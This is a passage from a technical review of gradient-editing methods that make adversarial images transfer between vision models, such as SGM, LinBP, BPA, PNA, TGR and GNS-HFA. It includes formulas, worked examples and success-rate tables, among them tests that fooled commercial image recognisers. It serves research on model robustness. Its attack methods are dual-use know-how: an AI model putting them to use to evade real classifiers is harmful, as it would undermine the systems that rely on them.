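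SGM helped in every case, but most of the gap between CNNs and transformers remained. With ResNet-50 as the source model, SGM nearly tripled the success rate on ConViT-B, though the attack still failed on 92% of images. The gains from ViT-B were smaller, between 1.5 and 6.6 points. They shrank further when the base attack already included an edit designed for transformers. For example, adding SGM to an attack that rescales token gradients raised success on TNT-S from 39.5% to 41.0%. When the source was MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with MLPs, SGM raised the success of the random-resizing attack by 10.4 points on ConViT-B and 7.3 points on VGG16.

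### Ignoring ReLU on the way back

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples transfer because deep networks behave much like linear models trained on the same data. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested this by making a surrogate more linear. They removed every ReLU from the last two groups of layers in a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. This reduced the network's accuracy, so they fine-tuned it.

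With perturbations of about 8/255, I-FGSM on the original VGG-19 fooled three other CNNs on an average of 63.7% of images. Removing the ReLUs raised this to 76.4%, and fine-tuning raised it to a peak of 91.5% before further training reduced it. With single-step FGSM, removing the ReLUs without fine-tuning lowered the average from 40.6% to 29.0%. Guo and colleagues concluded that a more linear surrogate helps only while it still classifies well, because the gradients of an inaccurate model differ from the target's.

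Their method, linear backpropagation (LinBP), avoids this compromise by leaving the forward pass alone. Let $W_k, \dots, W_d$ be the weights from layer $k$ to the last layer, and let $M_k$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each ReLU in layer $k$ that had a positive input and a 0 for each of the others. With $J$ for the derivative of the layers before $k$ and $z$ for the network's output, the ordinary gradient is

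$$J^{\top} W_k M_k W_{k+1} M_{k+1}\cdots W_d\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}.$$

LinBP drops the $M$ matrices:

$$J^{\top} W_k W_{k+1}\cdots W_d\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}.$$

If three ReLUs have inputs of 2, −1 and 3 and the gradient arriving at them is (0.4, −0.9, 0.1), ordinary backpropagation passes on (0.4, 0, 0.1), while LinBP passes on all three values. Layers before $k$ keep their normal derivatives. With the VGG-19, LinBP fooled the three CNNs on 91.2% of images without fine-tuning, about the same as the fine-tuned network.

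Residual blocks need a correction. Without the mask, the derivative of a block changes from $1 + W_i M_i W_{i+1}$ to $1 + W_i W_{i+1}$. In late layers, where most ReLUs are off, this makes the branch's part much larger and reduces the share of the gradient that flows through the skip connection. SGM suggests that this would hurt transfer. Guo and colleagues therefore multiply the branch's part by

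$$\alpha_i = \frac{\lVert W_i M_i W_{i+1}\rVert_2}{\lVert W_i W_{i+1}\rVert_2},$$

which restores its original size. If dropping the mask makes the branch's part four times as large, $\alpha_i$ is ¼.

The ImageNet experiments applied LinBP to the last eight blocks of a ResNet-50 and ran 300 small steps with a perturbation limit of about 13/255. Against five other CNNs, I-FGSM succeeded on an average of 38.6% of images alone, 52.1% with SGM, 75.5% with LinBP and 78.9% with both.

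### Restoring what ReLU and max-pooling block

Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, also changed the derivative of ReLU, but for a different reason. They argue that ReLU and max-pooling discard useful gradient, which weakens the connection between the loss and the input gradient. They want a derivative that varies smoothly with the size of each input, rather than full linearity.

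Their backward propagation attack (BPA) gives each ReLU the derivative of a smooth function called SiLU,

$$\sigma(z)\left(1 + z\,(1-\sigma(z))\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, as in the log-sigmoid rule.

| Input to the ReLU | Ordinary derivative | LinBP | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 1 | −0.03 |
| −2 | 0 | 1 | −0.09 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.07 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.09 |

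BPA passes back almost half the gradient at a ReLU whose input is just below zero, and very little when the input is far below zero. For inputs below about −1.3, the small gradient it passes back has the opposite sign.

For max-pooling, BPA uses a softmax to share the gradient among all the values in a window, with each value $v$ weighted in proportion to $e^{tv}$. If a window holds 2.0, 1.9, 0.5 and 0.1, ordinary backpropagation sends the whole gradient to the 2.0. With $t = 10$, which Wang, Tong and He use for ResNet-50, the 2.0 gets 73% and the 1.9 gets 27%. With $t = 1$, which they use for VGG-19, the shares are 44%, 40%, 10% and 7%.

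The comparison used a ResNet-50 surrogate, ten steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table shows success rates averaged over six ordinary CNNs and three adversarially trained ones. VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient using the average gradient at 20 random neighbours.

| Edit | PGD | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 26.9% | 41.2% |
| SGM | 26.3% | 34.8% | 48.5% |
| LinBP | 29.3% | 35.8% | 45.2% |
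| BPA, max-pooling only | 21.7% | 34.4% | – |
| BPA, ReLU only | 31.0% | 40.1% | – |
| BPA | 37.1% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| BPA and SGM | 44.5% | 53.5% | – |

LinBP's lead over SGM is much smaller here than in the original tests by Guo and colleagues. On the five CNNs attacked in both papers, at about 8/255, LinBP beat SGM by 46.2% to 32.0% in the original tests and by 40.5% to 36.6% here. The original tests used 300 steps and these used ten, which may explain the difference.

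ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer, close to the image, yet changing that layer's derivative adds four points to PGD's success rate and nearly eight to MI-FGSM's. Wang, Tong and He also tried randomly replacing zeros in the max-pooling derivative with ones. Replacing 30% of the zeros raised average success on both the ordinary CNNs and the adversarially trained ones. Replacing all of them lowered it from 33.5% to 29.8% on the ordinary CNNs but raised it from 13.0% to 18.2% on the adversarially trained ones. Replacing every zero sends the same gradient to every value in a pooling window, which is a kind of blur, and TI-FGSM's blur also helps mainly against defended models. Part of BPA's gain may therefore come from mild smoothing.

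BPA also improved targeted attacks run for 300 steps. It raised PGD's success rate on a DenseNet from 4.5% to 23.8%, compared with 15.1% for SGM and 16.1% for LinBP. Wang, Tong and He note that BPA may not apply directly to transformers, which lack the layers it edits.

### Moving away from the training data

*Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective* reports that adding a little random noise makes some images fool several models, and that adversarial examples made from those images transfer unusually well. It proposes that such images lie in regions with little training data, where no model has learned to classify reliably. If so, an attack should transfer better when it moves an image towards such a region.

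If $p$ is the density of the data, that direction is $-\nabla_x \log p$. With $u(x)$ for the surrogate's loss gradient scaled to length 1, the measure of alignment, called AAI, is

$$\mathrm{AAI} = \mathbb{E}\left[u(x)\cdot\left(-\nabla_x \log p(x\mid y)\right)\right].$$

Nobody knows $p$ for photographs, but integration by parts turns the expression into the average of $\sum_i \partial u_i/\partial x_i$, which depends only on the surrogate and a sample of images. This trick is called score matching.

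The intrinsic adversarial attack (IAA) changes the surrogate to increase AAI. It replaces ReLU with Softplus, $\log(1+e^{\beta z})/\beta$, and multiplies each residual branch by a factor λ, much as SGM does with γ. According to *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (2023), IAA finds λ by Bayesian optimisation, a search method for settings that take a lot of computation to test.

The AAI formula gives a reason to smooth the activation, because it depends on how the gradient's direction changes as the pixels change. A ReLU network's outputs are linear within small regions of the input, so much of that change happens in jumps between regions, which the derivatives don't capture. Softplus makes these jumps gradual. Its derivative is $\sigma(\beta z)$, which for β = 1 is 0.48 at −0.1 and 0.12 at −2, so it restores more of the blocked gradient than BPA and never reverses its sign.

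### What the surrogate loses

SGM, LinBP and BPA all run the original network forwards and a different one backwards, as *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) points out for LinBP. The edited vector is therefore not the gradient of the surrogate's loss, and generally not the gradient of any other loss. IAA is an exception if the attacker uses Softplus and λ in both passes, since the result is then the exact gradient of a modified network. Small steps along the edited vector are usually less effective on the surrogate than small steps along its true gradient.

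In untargeted attacks with many steps, modifying the gradient usually lowers success on the surrogate only slightly. SGM reduced PGD's success on the ResNet-152 surrogate from 99.91% to 99.87%. LinBP reduced success on Inception-v3 from 100% to 99.98% at 16/255, and from 99.96% to 96.28% at the tighter limit of 4/255, which leaves the attacker less room for error.

In single-step attacks, modifying the gradient can raise success on the surrogate itself. LinBP raised FGSM's success on the surrogate ResNet-50 from 86.5% to 90.5% at a perturbation budget of about 13/255. This can happen because the gradient is the best direction only for very small steps. Wu and colleagues found that SGM also beat FGSM on the surrogate, except at budgets below about 2/255.

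Guo and colleagues, however, found that SGM lowered FGSM's success rate on the ResNet-50 surrogate from 86.5% to 84.3% and its average transfer success rate from 36.1% to 33.1%. Wu and colleagues had reported that SGM improved one-step transfer from both ResNet-152 and a DenseNet. The two studies used different surrogates and may have used different values of γ.

Targeted attacks can lose far more success on the surrogate. On Inception-v3 at 16/255, PGD reached the chosen class on the surrogate for 99.98% of images, and adding LinBP cut this to 4.26%. The same change raised untargeted transfer from Inception-v3 from 44.1% to 87.3%. On ResNet-50, targeted success on the surrogate fell only from 100% to 99.16%, so the loss depends heavily on the network. Targeted attacks probably tolerate less error in the gradient direction because they have to reach a single class, while untargeted attacks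 succeed with any wrong class.

### Which explanation fits the tests

Wu and colleagues believe SGM works because skip connections expose low-level features, which different networks share. The results on Inception-v3 weaken this explanation. Favouring its shorter routes raised success on VGG16 by almost 16 points, even though Inception-v3 has no connections that copy early features forwards unchanged and most of its blocks have at least one convolution on every path. Short routes may help for another reason, such as passing through fewer layers that are specific to the surrogate.

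Linearity is the proposed explanation for LinBP's success, and the experiments with a retrained VGG-19 support it, since that surrogate was more linear. But when Wang, Tong and He replaced a random share of the zeros in ResNet-50's ReLU derivatives with ones, the success rate rose from 26.7% with no replacement to 32.4% with half replaced, then stayed about level. It was 32.3% with all of them replaced, which makes the backward pass fully linear through those layers. BPA's ReLU edit is also much closer to the ordinary derivative than LinBP's, yet it beat LinBP by 1.7 points with PGD and 4.3 points with MI-FGSM.

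On a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet, LinBP had almost no effect with MI-FGSM (20.7%, against 20.8% without it), while BPA reached 37.4%. Much of BPA's gain may come from its edit to max-pooling, since VGG-19 has five max-pooling layers. Wang, Tong and He report separate results for BPA's two edits only on ResNet-50.

The ordinary gradient already describes exactly how the surrogate's loss responds to a tiny change, so BPA can't literally make the gradient more relevant to the loss, as the BPA paper claims. A ReLU with a negative input has a derivative of zero because a tiny change there does nothing. A larger change might turn the ReLU on, especially if its input is close to zero, and BPA restores the most gradient to ReLUs with inputs close to zero. BPA can therefore be read as estimating the effect of the finite perturbation that the attacker will make.

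Their evidence that lost gradient harms transfer is also weak. Setting a random half of the gradient's entries to zero partway through ResNet-50 lowered average success only from 26.7% to 25.2%. Removing chosen parts of the gradient can even help. An edit tested by Wang, Mo and colleagues, which masks the least important parameters during the backward pass, raised PGD's success on VGG16 from 45.0% to 50.8% with ResNet-50 as the source model, but lowered it from 29.7% to 21.6% with Inception-v3.

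SGM keeps more of its gain than the ReLU edits when the base attack changes from PGD to VMI-FGSM. LinBP's gain falls from 11.7 points to 4.0 and BPA's from 19.5 to 12.3, while SGM's only falls from 8.7 to 7.3. VMI-FGSM's averaging over neighbours may already provide part of the ReLU edits' effect. A ReLU that is on for some neighbours and off for others passes part of the gradient on average, which resembles a smoothed derivative. Averaging does not similarly reproduce SGM's reweighting of the routes through residual blocks. With PGD, SGM adds seven points to BPA, which also suggests that the two work differently.

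The data-distribution argument is the hardest to test against the others, because it could apply to any edit that raises AAI. Wang, Mo and colleagues use it to explain SGM and prove that some γ between 0 and 1 gives an AAI at least as high as the ordinary gradient's. The proof covers a single residual block with two inputs and a hinge loss, under conditions on the block's derivatives. They don't show how large the improvement is or whether γ = 0.6, the value they use in their experiments, achieves it.

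## Cutting the attention path in vision transformers

In a transformer block, SGM weakens the entire gradient that flows back through the attention module. Attacks designed for ViTs treat the gradient through the values differently from the gradient through the attention map.

### The product rule inside an attention layer

In the attention output $Z = AV$, both the map $A$ and the values $V = XW_V$ depend on the incoming tokens $X$. By the product rule, a small change $dX$ therefore changes the output by

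$$dZ = A\,(dX)\,W_V + (dA)\,V.$$

The first term is the effect of changing the values while the attention map stays fixed, and the second is the effect of changing the map while the values stay fixed. In the backward pass, the gradient that reaches the tokens through the values is $A^{\top} G\, W_V^{\top}$, where $G$ is the gradient of the loss at $Z$. The gradient through the map starts as $G V^{\top}$ at $A$ and continues through the softmax to the queries $Q$ and keys $K$.

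Suppose a token attends to two others with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and their values are 2 and −1. The output is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the first value at a rate of 0.1 and shifts attention weight from the first token to the second at a rate of 0.05. The value term of the derivative is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the attention map term is −0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × (−1) = −0.15. The true derivative is their sum, −0.08, so dropping the map term reverses the sign of the pixel's gradient.

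### Treating the map as a constant

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*. Their Pay No Attention (PNA) attack runs the surrogate forwards as usual but treats $A$ as a constant in the backward pass, which sets $dA$ to zero. The attention map still appears in the value term, so its weights still determine how much gradient each token receives, but the gradient no longer accounts for how those weights would change with the input.

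Their main reason is that attention patterns are highly specific to one model. To test the idea, they split the 12 attention layers of a ViT-B/16 into three groups of four and tried all eight combinations of keeping or cutting the attention map gradients in each group. With ten steps of I-FGSM and a perturbation limit of 16/255, keeping every map gradient gave the lowest success rate on other ViTs, 29.9%, and cutting them all gave the highest, 42.5%.

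They also suggest that PNA helps by reducing interactions between patches, because earlier work had linked strong interactions within a perturbation to poor transfer. This explanation has less support. The value term still mixes gradients from different tokens, since $A^{\top}G$ is a weighted sum over all of them. In the same paper, an attack that penalises interactions directly averaged 27.1% against eight ViTs, barely above the 26.2% for I-FGSM. That attack was designed for CNNs, though, and may not reduce interactions much in a ViT.

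### Separating PNA from PatchOut

Wei, Chen and colleagues combined PNA with PatchOut, and later papers often test the two as a single method. PatchOut leaves the attention gradient intact. At each step, it picks 130 of the image's 196 patches at random and applies the perturbation only to those, so the surrogate receives the other patches unaltered and the loss gives no gradient for them. Building the perturbation from many different subsets of patches is intended to make it fit the surrogate less closely.

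The combined attack has a third component, a term that rewards perturbations with a large Euclidean length. With $M$ for the mask of chosen patches, the attacker maximises

$$L\left(f(x + M\odot\delta), y\right) + \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_2.$$

The length term has a large effect despite its small weight (λ = 0.1). Its gradient, $\lambda\delta/\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, has the same sign as the existing perturbation at every pixel, and the mask doesn't apply to it. In a patch that PatchOut has left out, it is the only gradient, so a sign step moves each pixel a full step further in the direction it has already moved. PatchOut alone updates a patch in about 6.6 of ten steps on average, but with the length term, a patch keeps moving at every step after its first update.

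The ablation fits this account. It used 2,000 images, a ViT-B/16 surrogate and no momentum.

| Components | Other ViTs | Ordinary CNNs | Adversarially trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 10.6% | 5.5% |
| PatchOut | 34.9% | 12.6% | 7.1% |
| Length term | 37.8% | 16.6% | 10.0% |
| PNA | 42.5% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| PatchOut and length term | 48.8% | 24.6% | 14.7% |
| PNA and length term | 49.7% | 22.4% | 13.5% |
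| All three | 59.2% | 36.2% | 23.9% |

PNA is the most effective single component. Against ordinary CNNs, PatchOut adds two points and the length term six, but together they add fourteen. Adding PNA to both brings another ten points against ViTs and twelve against ordinary CNNs, so PNA still helps when the other two are in use. The baseline against ViTs is 27.0% here but 29.9% in the experiment with groups of layers, although the figure for PNA is the same in both. PNA by itself therefore adds between 12.5 and 15.5 points against ViTs, depending on the baseline.

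The main experiments used ViT-B/16, PiT-B, CaiT-S-24 and Visformer-S as surrogates. With perturbations limited to 16/255, the full attack had average success rates of 58.7% against eight ViTs, 42.6% against four ordinary CNNs and 22.4% against three adversarially trained CNNs. MI-FGSM, which uses momentum alone, reached 49.1%, 35.6% and 21.5%, so the full attack was hardly better against adversarially trained CNNs. Adding momentum to the full attack raised its averages to 59.7%, 48.8% and 30.1%.

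### Adding links from deeper blocks

In *Improving the Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers with Virtual Dense Connection*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) scaled down the gradient of each component of a ViT in turn and found that the skip connection's gradient affected transfer the most. From this they reasoned that earlier layers should receive more gradient from deeper blocks.

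The virtual dense connection (VDC) method adds links that carry gradients from deeper attention maps and MLP blocks back to earlier parts of the network without changing the forward pass. One simple way to make such a link is to add $u - c$ to a later signal, where $u$ is an earlier signal and $c$ is a copy of it that the backward pass treats as a constant. The difference is always zero, so it doesn't change the prediction, but it has a derivative of 1 with respect to $u$, so gradient flows through it.

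The two-block example used for residual networks shows the likely effect. Ordinary backpropagation gives $1 + a + b + ab$, where $b$ is the derivative of the deeper branch. A link that delivers the deeper branch's gradient a second time, without sending it through the earlier branch, gives $1 + a + 2b + ab$. If $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 2, the long route, $ab$, falls from 22% to 15% of the total. SGM also shifts weight towards short routes, but by weakening the long ones.

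Zhang, Huang and colleagues report that VDC improved on earlier attacks by 8.2% for transfer between ViTs and by 7.2% for transfer from ViTs to CNNs. In tests by Wang, Mo and colleagues with a ViT-B surrogate, VDC fooled TNT-S on 31.9% of images, about the same as SGM's 32.6%. Combining the two raised the rate to 36.0%, so VDC's links improve transfer at least partly in a way that SGM doesn't.

### Weakening the gradient by changing the forward pass

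Unlike PNA and VDC, which do not change the surrogate's prediction, forward propagation refinement (FPR) changes the surrogate's forward pass, and the backward pass then runs through the altered network. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method.

Its first component, attention map diversification (AMD), multiplies every attention weight by a random number and applies a second softmax to each row:

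$$A' = \mathrm{softmax}(A\odot M), \qquad M_{ij}\sim U(1-d,\,1+d).$$

For ViT-B, $d$ is 25, so the multipliers run from −24 to 26. Each row of the attention map has nearly 200 weights that add up to 1, and most are so small that even a large multiplier leaves them near zero. The second softmax then makes these weights nearly equal. AMD therefore has its largest effect on the few large weights, which it randomly amplifies or removes. Ren, Zhao and colleagues see this as a way to imitate unknown models.

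They also argue that AMD makes the gradient through the map vanish. With $S = A\odot M$, the derivative of a softmax output with respect to its own input is

$$\frac{\partial A'_{ij}}{\partial S_{ij}} = A'_{ij}\,(1 - A'_{ij}),$$

which approaches zero when $A'_{ij}$ is close to 0 or 1. Large multipliers push the strong links towards those extremes. But the chain rule also multiplies by $M_{ij}$ on the way from $S$ back to $A$, and this can offset the small derivative. The next table works through a link with half of a token's attention, with the other half spread evenly over 196 tokens.

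| Multiplier | New attention weight | Gradient passed back through the link, relative to no AMD |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

Over the whole range, AMD weakens this link's gradient for about five in six multipliers and strengthens it for the rest. Ren, Zhao and colleagues call the attenuation mild.

The second component, momentum token embedding (MTE), keeps a running sum of the tokens that leave each attention and MLP part:

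$$\hat E_t = \eta\,\hat E_{t-1} + s\,E_t.$$

For ViT-B, $\eta$ is 0.3 and $s$ is 0.8. If the tokens didn't change between steps, the surrogate would use 0.8 times their normal value at the first step, 1.04 times at the second and eventually 1.14 times. Ren, Zhao and colleagues say this steadies the tokens against errors at any one step.

MTE also weakens the gradient. The stored tokens come from earlier steps and act as constants, so the derivative of $\hat E_t$ with respect to $E_t$ is $s$. If the attacker applies MTE before adding the skip connection, each branch derivative shrinks to $s = 0.8$ of its size, as under SGM with γ = 0.8. The weight of a route through all 24 branches of a ViT-B, relative to the all-skip route, would then fall to 0.5% of its original value. Ren, Zhao and colleagues didn't include SGM among their baselines, so their tests don't show whether MTE's benefit comes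 from the stored tokens or from this scaling.

They built all the attacks on MI-FGSM, with ten steps and a limit of 16/255. The next table averages success over six ordinary CNNs.

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | PNA and PatchOut | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 50.2% | 65.5% | 83.8% |
| CaiT-S | 58.7% | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| PiT-T | 62.6% | 72.9% | 82.4% |
| DeiT-B | 66.8% | 72.5% | 87.9% |

The gain from PNA and PatchOut ranges from 4.5 points on CaiT-S to 15.3 on ViT-B. On CaiT-S, they lowered the success rate on the surrogate itself from 98.8% to 88.2%, while it was 100% with FPR.

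FPR's advantage is much smaller against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Using images crafted on ViT-B, it succeeded 50.7% of the time, compared with 45.6% for PNA and PatchOut and 43.9% for MI-FGSM. It did much better against defences that clean or compress the image. In tests on two commercial image recognisers, with 50 images each, FPR fooled Baidu's on four more images than token gradient regularisation (TGR), which edits extreme token gradients, and Alibaba's on one more.

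With ViT-B as the surrogate, MTE alone fooled the CNNs on 79.6% of images and AMD alone on 78.4%. Removing attention blocks outright at the same positions as AMD fooled them on only 58.9%.

AMD also depends heavily on which blocks it changes. By default, it changes five of ViT-B's 12 blocks. When it changed all 12, it succeeded on 47.0% of images, fewer than plain MI-FGSM. When Ren, Zhao and colleagues chose five blocks at random, the full FPR attack's success rate fell from 83.8% to 70.7%, below TGR's 76.2%. They suggest starting with the first block, adding one every three to five blocks and then trying neighbouring blocks.

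### Do attention gradients help or hurt?

PNA succeeds by removing the gradient through attention maps, while VDC succeeds by adding more paths for backpropagating the gradients of deeper attention maps. The conflict is sharper with some later attacks, which weaken attention gradients only in the deep layers, the same layers whose gradients VDC uses.

PNA and VDC could be compatible if gradients transfer poorly because they pass through many attention maps in a row. A gradient from a map in the last block normally passes through every earlier block and picks up another surrogate-specific term at each. PNA removes all those terms, while VDC's links would let the deep gradient avoid them.

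The experiment with eight combinations partly tests this idea. One combination kept the map gradients in the last four layers and cut them in the first eight, so deep attention gradients reached the pixels without passing through the map routes in those eight layers. If deep attention gradients were useful once freed from the earlier ones, this combination should have beaten cutting the map gradients in all layers, but cutting them all worked best. This is evidence against the idea, but it isn't decisive, because the gradients still had to pass through the earlier value routes and MLPs that VDC's links could bypass.

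Ren, Zhao and colleagues compared several edits at the same five blocks of a ViT-B and averaged the success rates over ViTs and CNNs. MI-FGSM, which keeps the full attention gradients, succeeded on 50.9% of images. PNA, which sets these gradients to zero, reached 60.6%, and TGR, which leaves very small ones, reached 63.2%. AMD reached 80.3% without removing them entirely. Full attention gradients therefore seem to lower the success rate, but success doesn't keep rising as they approach zero. TGR also edits the gradients of MLPs, queries, keys and values, and AMD changes the forward pass, so their higher success rates don't show that a little attention gradient is better than none.

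In another ablation, from *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (2023), TGR gained more from editing gradients in the attention component of a ViT-B/16 than in any other component. This is further evidence that attention gradients need correcting, but it doesn't show whether they should be removed, shrunk or rerouted.

These ablations don't settle the conflict. PNA and TGR predate VDC, and Ren, Zhao and colleagues didn't test it. VDC adds links for MLP blocks as well as attention maps. Its gain could therefore come from the MLP links, or from giving short routes more weight, even if the extra attention gradients do harm. Running VDC with only its MLP links, with only its attention links, and with PNA applied inside every block would separate these possibilities.

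## Rescaling token and channel gradients in vision transformers

PNA removes a whole path from the backward pass. Other attacks built for ViTs keep most of the paths and weaken selected entries of the gradient, each of which belongs to one token and one channel. Researchers disagree about which entries overfit the surrogate.

### Removing extreme token gradients

Token gradient regularization (TGR) removes the largest and smallest gradients in each block. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* argues that tokens with extreme gradients tend to reflect features specific to the surrogate model. These tokens also raise the variance of the gradient inside the network. VMI-FGSM doesn't address this variance directly because it adjusts only the input gradient.

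TGR edits three parts of each block during the backward pass:

- At the MLP, it ranks the tokens within each channel by the size of their gradients and sets the largest and the smallest to zero.
- At the layer that produces the queries, keys and values (QKV), it does the same.
- At the attention map, each entry belongs to a pair of tokens. TGR finds the largest and smallest entries in each map and sets everything in their rows and columns to zero.

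TGR also multiplies the gradients by 0.25 at the MLP and the attention map, and by 0.75 at QKV. With 197 tokens, the removal affects about 1% of the entries at the MLP and QKV and about 2% at the attention map. (The published pseudocode zeroes the whole row of an extreme token, while the text describes removing single entries.)

Suppose four tokens have gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 10 in one QKV channel. Setting the smallest and largest to zero leaves 0, 2, 3 and 0, and scaling by 0.75 then gives 0, 1.5, 2.25 and 0. Most of the channel's gradient is lost with the 10, while removing the 1 has little effect.

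The scaling could matter as much as the removal. Like SGM, it weakens the gradients through the MLP and attention branches but not through the skip connections around them. It also weakens the gradient through the attention map more than the gradient through the values, because both factors scale the map's gradient while only the 0.75 scales the values' gradient, so TGR is partly a softer version of PNA.

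The variance argument rests on measurements from 100 images. Averaged over the blocks of a ViT-B/16, the gradient variance was 38.7 under MI-FGSM, 19.1 under VMI-FGSM and 4.4 under TGR. But multiplying every gradient by 0.25 would cut the variance to a sixteenth without changing the sign step, so a lower variance isn't evidence of a better direction. The success rates don't follow the variance closely either. With ViT-B/16 as the source model, TGR fooled four ordinary CNNs on 42.7% of images and VMI-FGSM on 41.3%, although TGR's variance was less than a quarter as large. TGR's clearer advantage over VMI-FGSM is that it computes one gradient per step instead of 21.

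The main tests used ten steps, momentum and a perturbation limit of 16/255, with four surrogates: ViT-B/16, PiT-B, CaiT-S/24 and Visformer-S. On average, TGR fooled the other ViTs on 74.0% of images, compared with 65.2% for PNA and 49.8% for MI-FGSM. Against ordinary CNNs, the averages were 56.7% for TGR, 49.4% for PNA and 36.4% for MI-FGSM. TGR's gain over PNA on CNNs ranged from about 13 percentage points with PiT-B to about two with CaiT-S/24.

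The next table shows TGR's ablation on ViT-B/16. The ViT column includes the surrogate itself.

| Parts edited | ViTs | Ordinary CNNs | Adversarially trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 29.0% | 19.5% |
| MLP | 57.3% | 30.0% | 19.9% |
| QKV | 64.1% | 33.7% | 23.1% |
| Attention map | 67.4% | 38.1% | 25.4% |
| Attention map and QKV | 69.7% | 40.0% | 27.3% |
| All three | 73.6% | 42.7% | 29.3% |

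Editing the MLP alone adds only about one point, but combining that edit with the other two adds almost four points on ViTs. Each row of the table combines removal with scaling, so the table doesn't show which of them helped. A separate test varied the number of extreme tokens removed at each end. Success rose when this number went from zero to one and fell once it exceeded three. If scaling stayed on throughout, removing a few tokens improves on scaling alone.

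TGR also works on the feature maps of a CNN. With a ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it fooled an ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 on 67.6% of images, compared with 50.8% for MI-FGSM and 58.6% for VMI-FGSM. Against an adversarially trained version of the same target, VMI-FGSM had a higher success rate than TGR, 21.5% compared with 17.2%.

### Shrinking mild gradients instead

In *Enhancing Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers through Gradient Normalization Scaling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view. They argue that large gradients give the attack its strength, and that overfitting comes mainly from smaller ones, which they call mild gradients. Their attack, GNS-HFA, shrinks mild gradients (gradient normalization scaling, or GNS) and transforms the input (high-frequency adaptation, or HFA).

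GNS works on the channels of the queries, keys and values. For channel $l$ with gradient $g_l$, it computes the average size $\mu_l$ of the entries. It then takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these averages over all channels. A channel counts as mild if $\mu_l < \mu + u\sigma$, where $u$ is normally 1, and GNS replaces its gradient with

$$g_l \cdot \tanh\left(\left|\frac{g_l - \mu}{\sigma}\right|\right).$$

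The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1, so entries near $\mu$ shrink the most and entries far from it barely change. Channels above the threshold keep their full gradient.

For comparison with TGR, suppose four channels have the single entries 1, 2, 3 and 10, respectively. Then $\mu$ is 4, $\sigma$ is 3.54 and the threshold is 7.54, so the first three channels are mild.

| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
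|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGR at QKV | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| GNS | 0.69 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 10 |

TGR keeps the middle values and discards the 10, while GNS keeps the 10 and shrinks the other three. GNS shrinks the 3 more than the 1 because 3 is closer to the mean, which leaves the third entry smaller than the second. GNS also increases the variance of the four numbers from 12.5 to 15.7.

As printed, the formula treats positive and negative gradients differently because it subtracts an average of absolute values from a signed gradient. An entry of 3 becomes 0.83, but an entry of −3 in its place would become −2.89. The argument doesn't require this asymmetry, so the printed formula may not match the code.

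HFA makes 20 altered copies of the image at each step and averages their gradients. It makes each copy by randomly rescaling the image's frequencies, as GE-AdvGAN does, but also multiplies them by a fixed mask that rises from ¼ at the lowest frequency to almost 1 at the highest. Zhu and colleagues chose this mask because their attribution maps suggested that ViTs rely more on high frequencies than CNNs do.

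The lowest frequency is the image's average brightness, so the mask also makes each copy about a quarter as bright. Lin and colleagues found with CNNs that averaging gradients over darkened copies improves transfer by itself, which could explain part of HFA's effect. There is also little evidence that favouring high frequencies helps. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, HFA alone had an average success rate of 62.4% over 15 models, including the surrogate, while SSA, the earlier frequency-based attack that inspired it, averaged 66.8%.

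The full method did much better than either in tests with the same four surrogates, ten steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table shows the average success rate over the models the attacker had no access to.

| Attack | Other ViTs | Ordinary CNNs | Adversarially trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 50.0% | 36.8% | 21.7% |
| SSA | 73.6% | 67.6% | 60.7% |
| TGR | 78.0% | 65.0% | 41.7% |
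| GNS-HFA | 89.1% | 80.2% | 68.9% |

TGR computes one gradient per step and GNS-HFA computes 20, so this comparison says little about which gradients to edit.

### Are extreme or mild gradients to blame?

TGR is more fairly compared with GNS alone, without HFA. In tests by Zhu and colleagues with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, GNS averaged 62.5% over the same 15 models and TGR averaged 62.6%, so shrinking mild channels worked about as well as removing extreme tokens. Adding HFA raised the GNS average to 73.2%, which accounts for GNS-HFA's lead over TGR on this surrogate.

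Zhu and colleagues also tested the two explanations by removing either the mild or the extreme gradients and varying the threshold $u$ from −1 to 1. Removing the mild gradients gave more transferable attacks than removing the extreme ones at every threshold. On CaiT-S/24, however, all the average success rates were between 75.5% and 77.25%, so the difference was at most 1.75 points. This only weakly supports the claim that mild gradients are the main cause of poor transfer.

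The test also removed unequal numbers of channels. If the channel averages were normally distributed, 84% of channels would count as mild at $u = 1$ and 16% at $u = -1$. If every channel that isn't mild counts as extreme, removing one group means attacking with the other alone. In that case, attacks using either group alone transferred almost equally well, which suggests that neither group is especially harmful.

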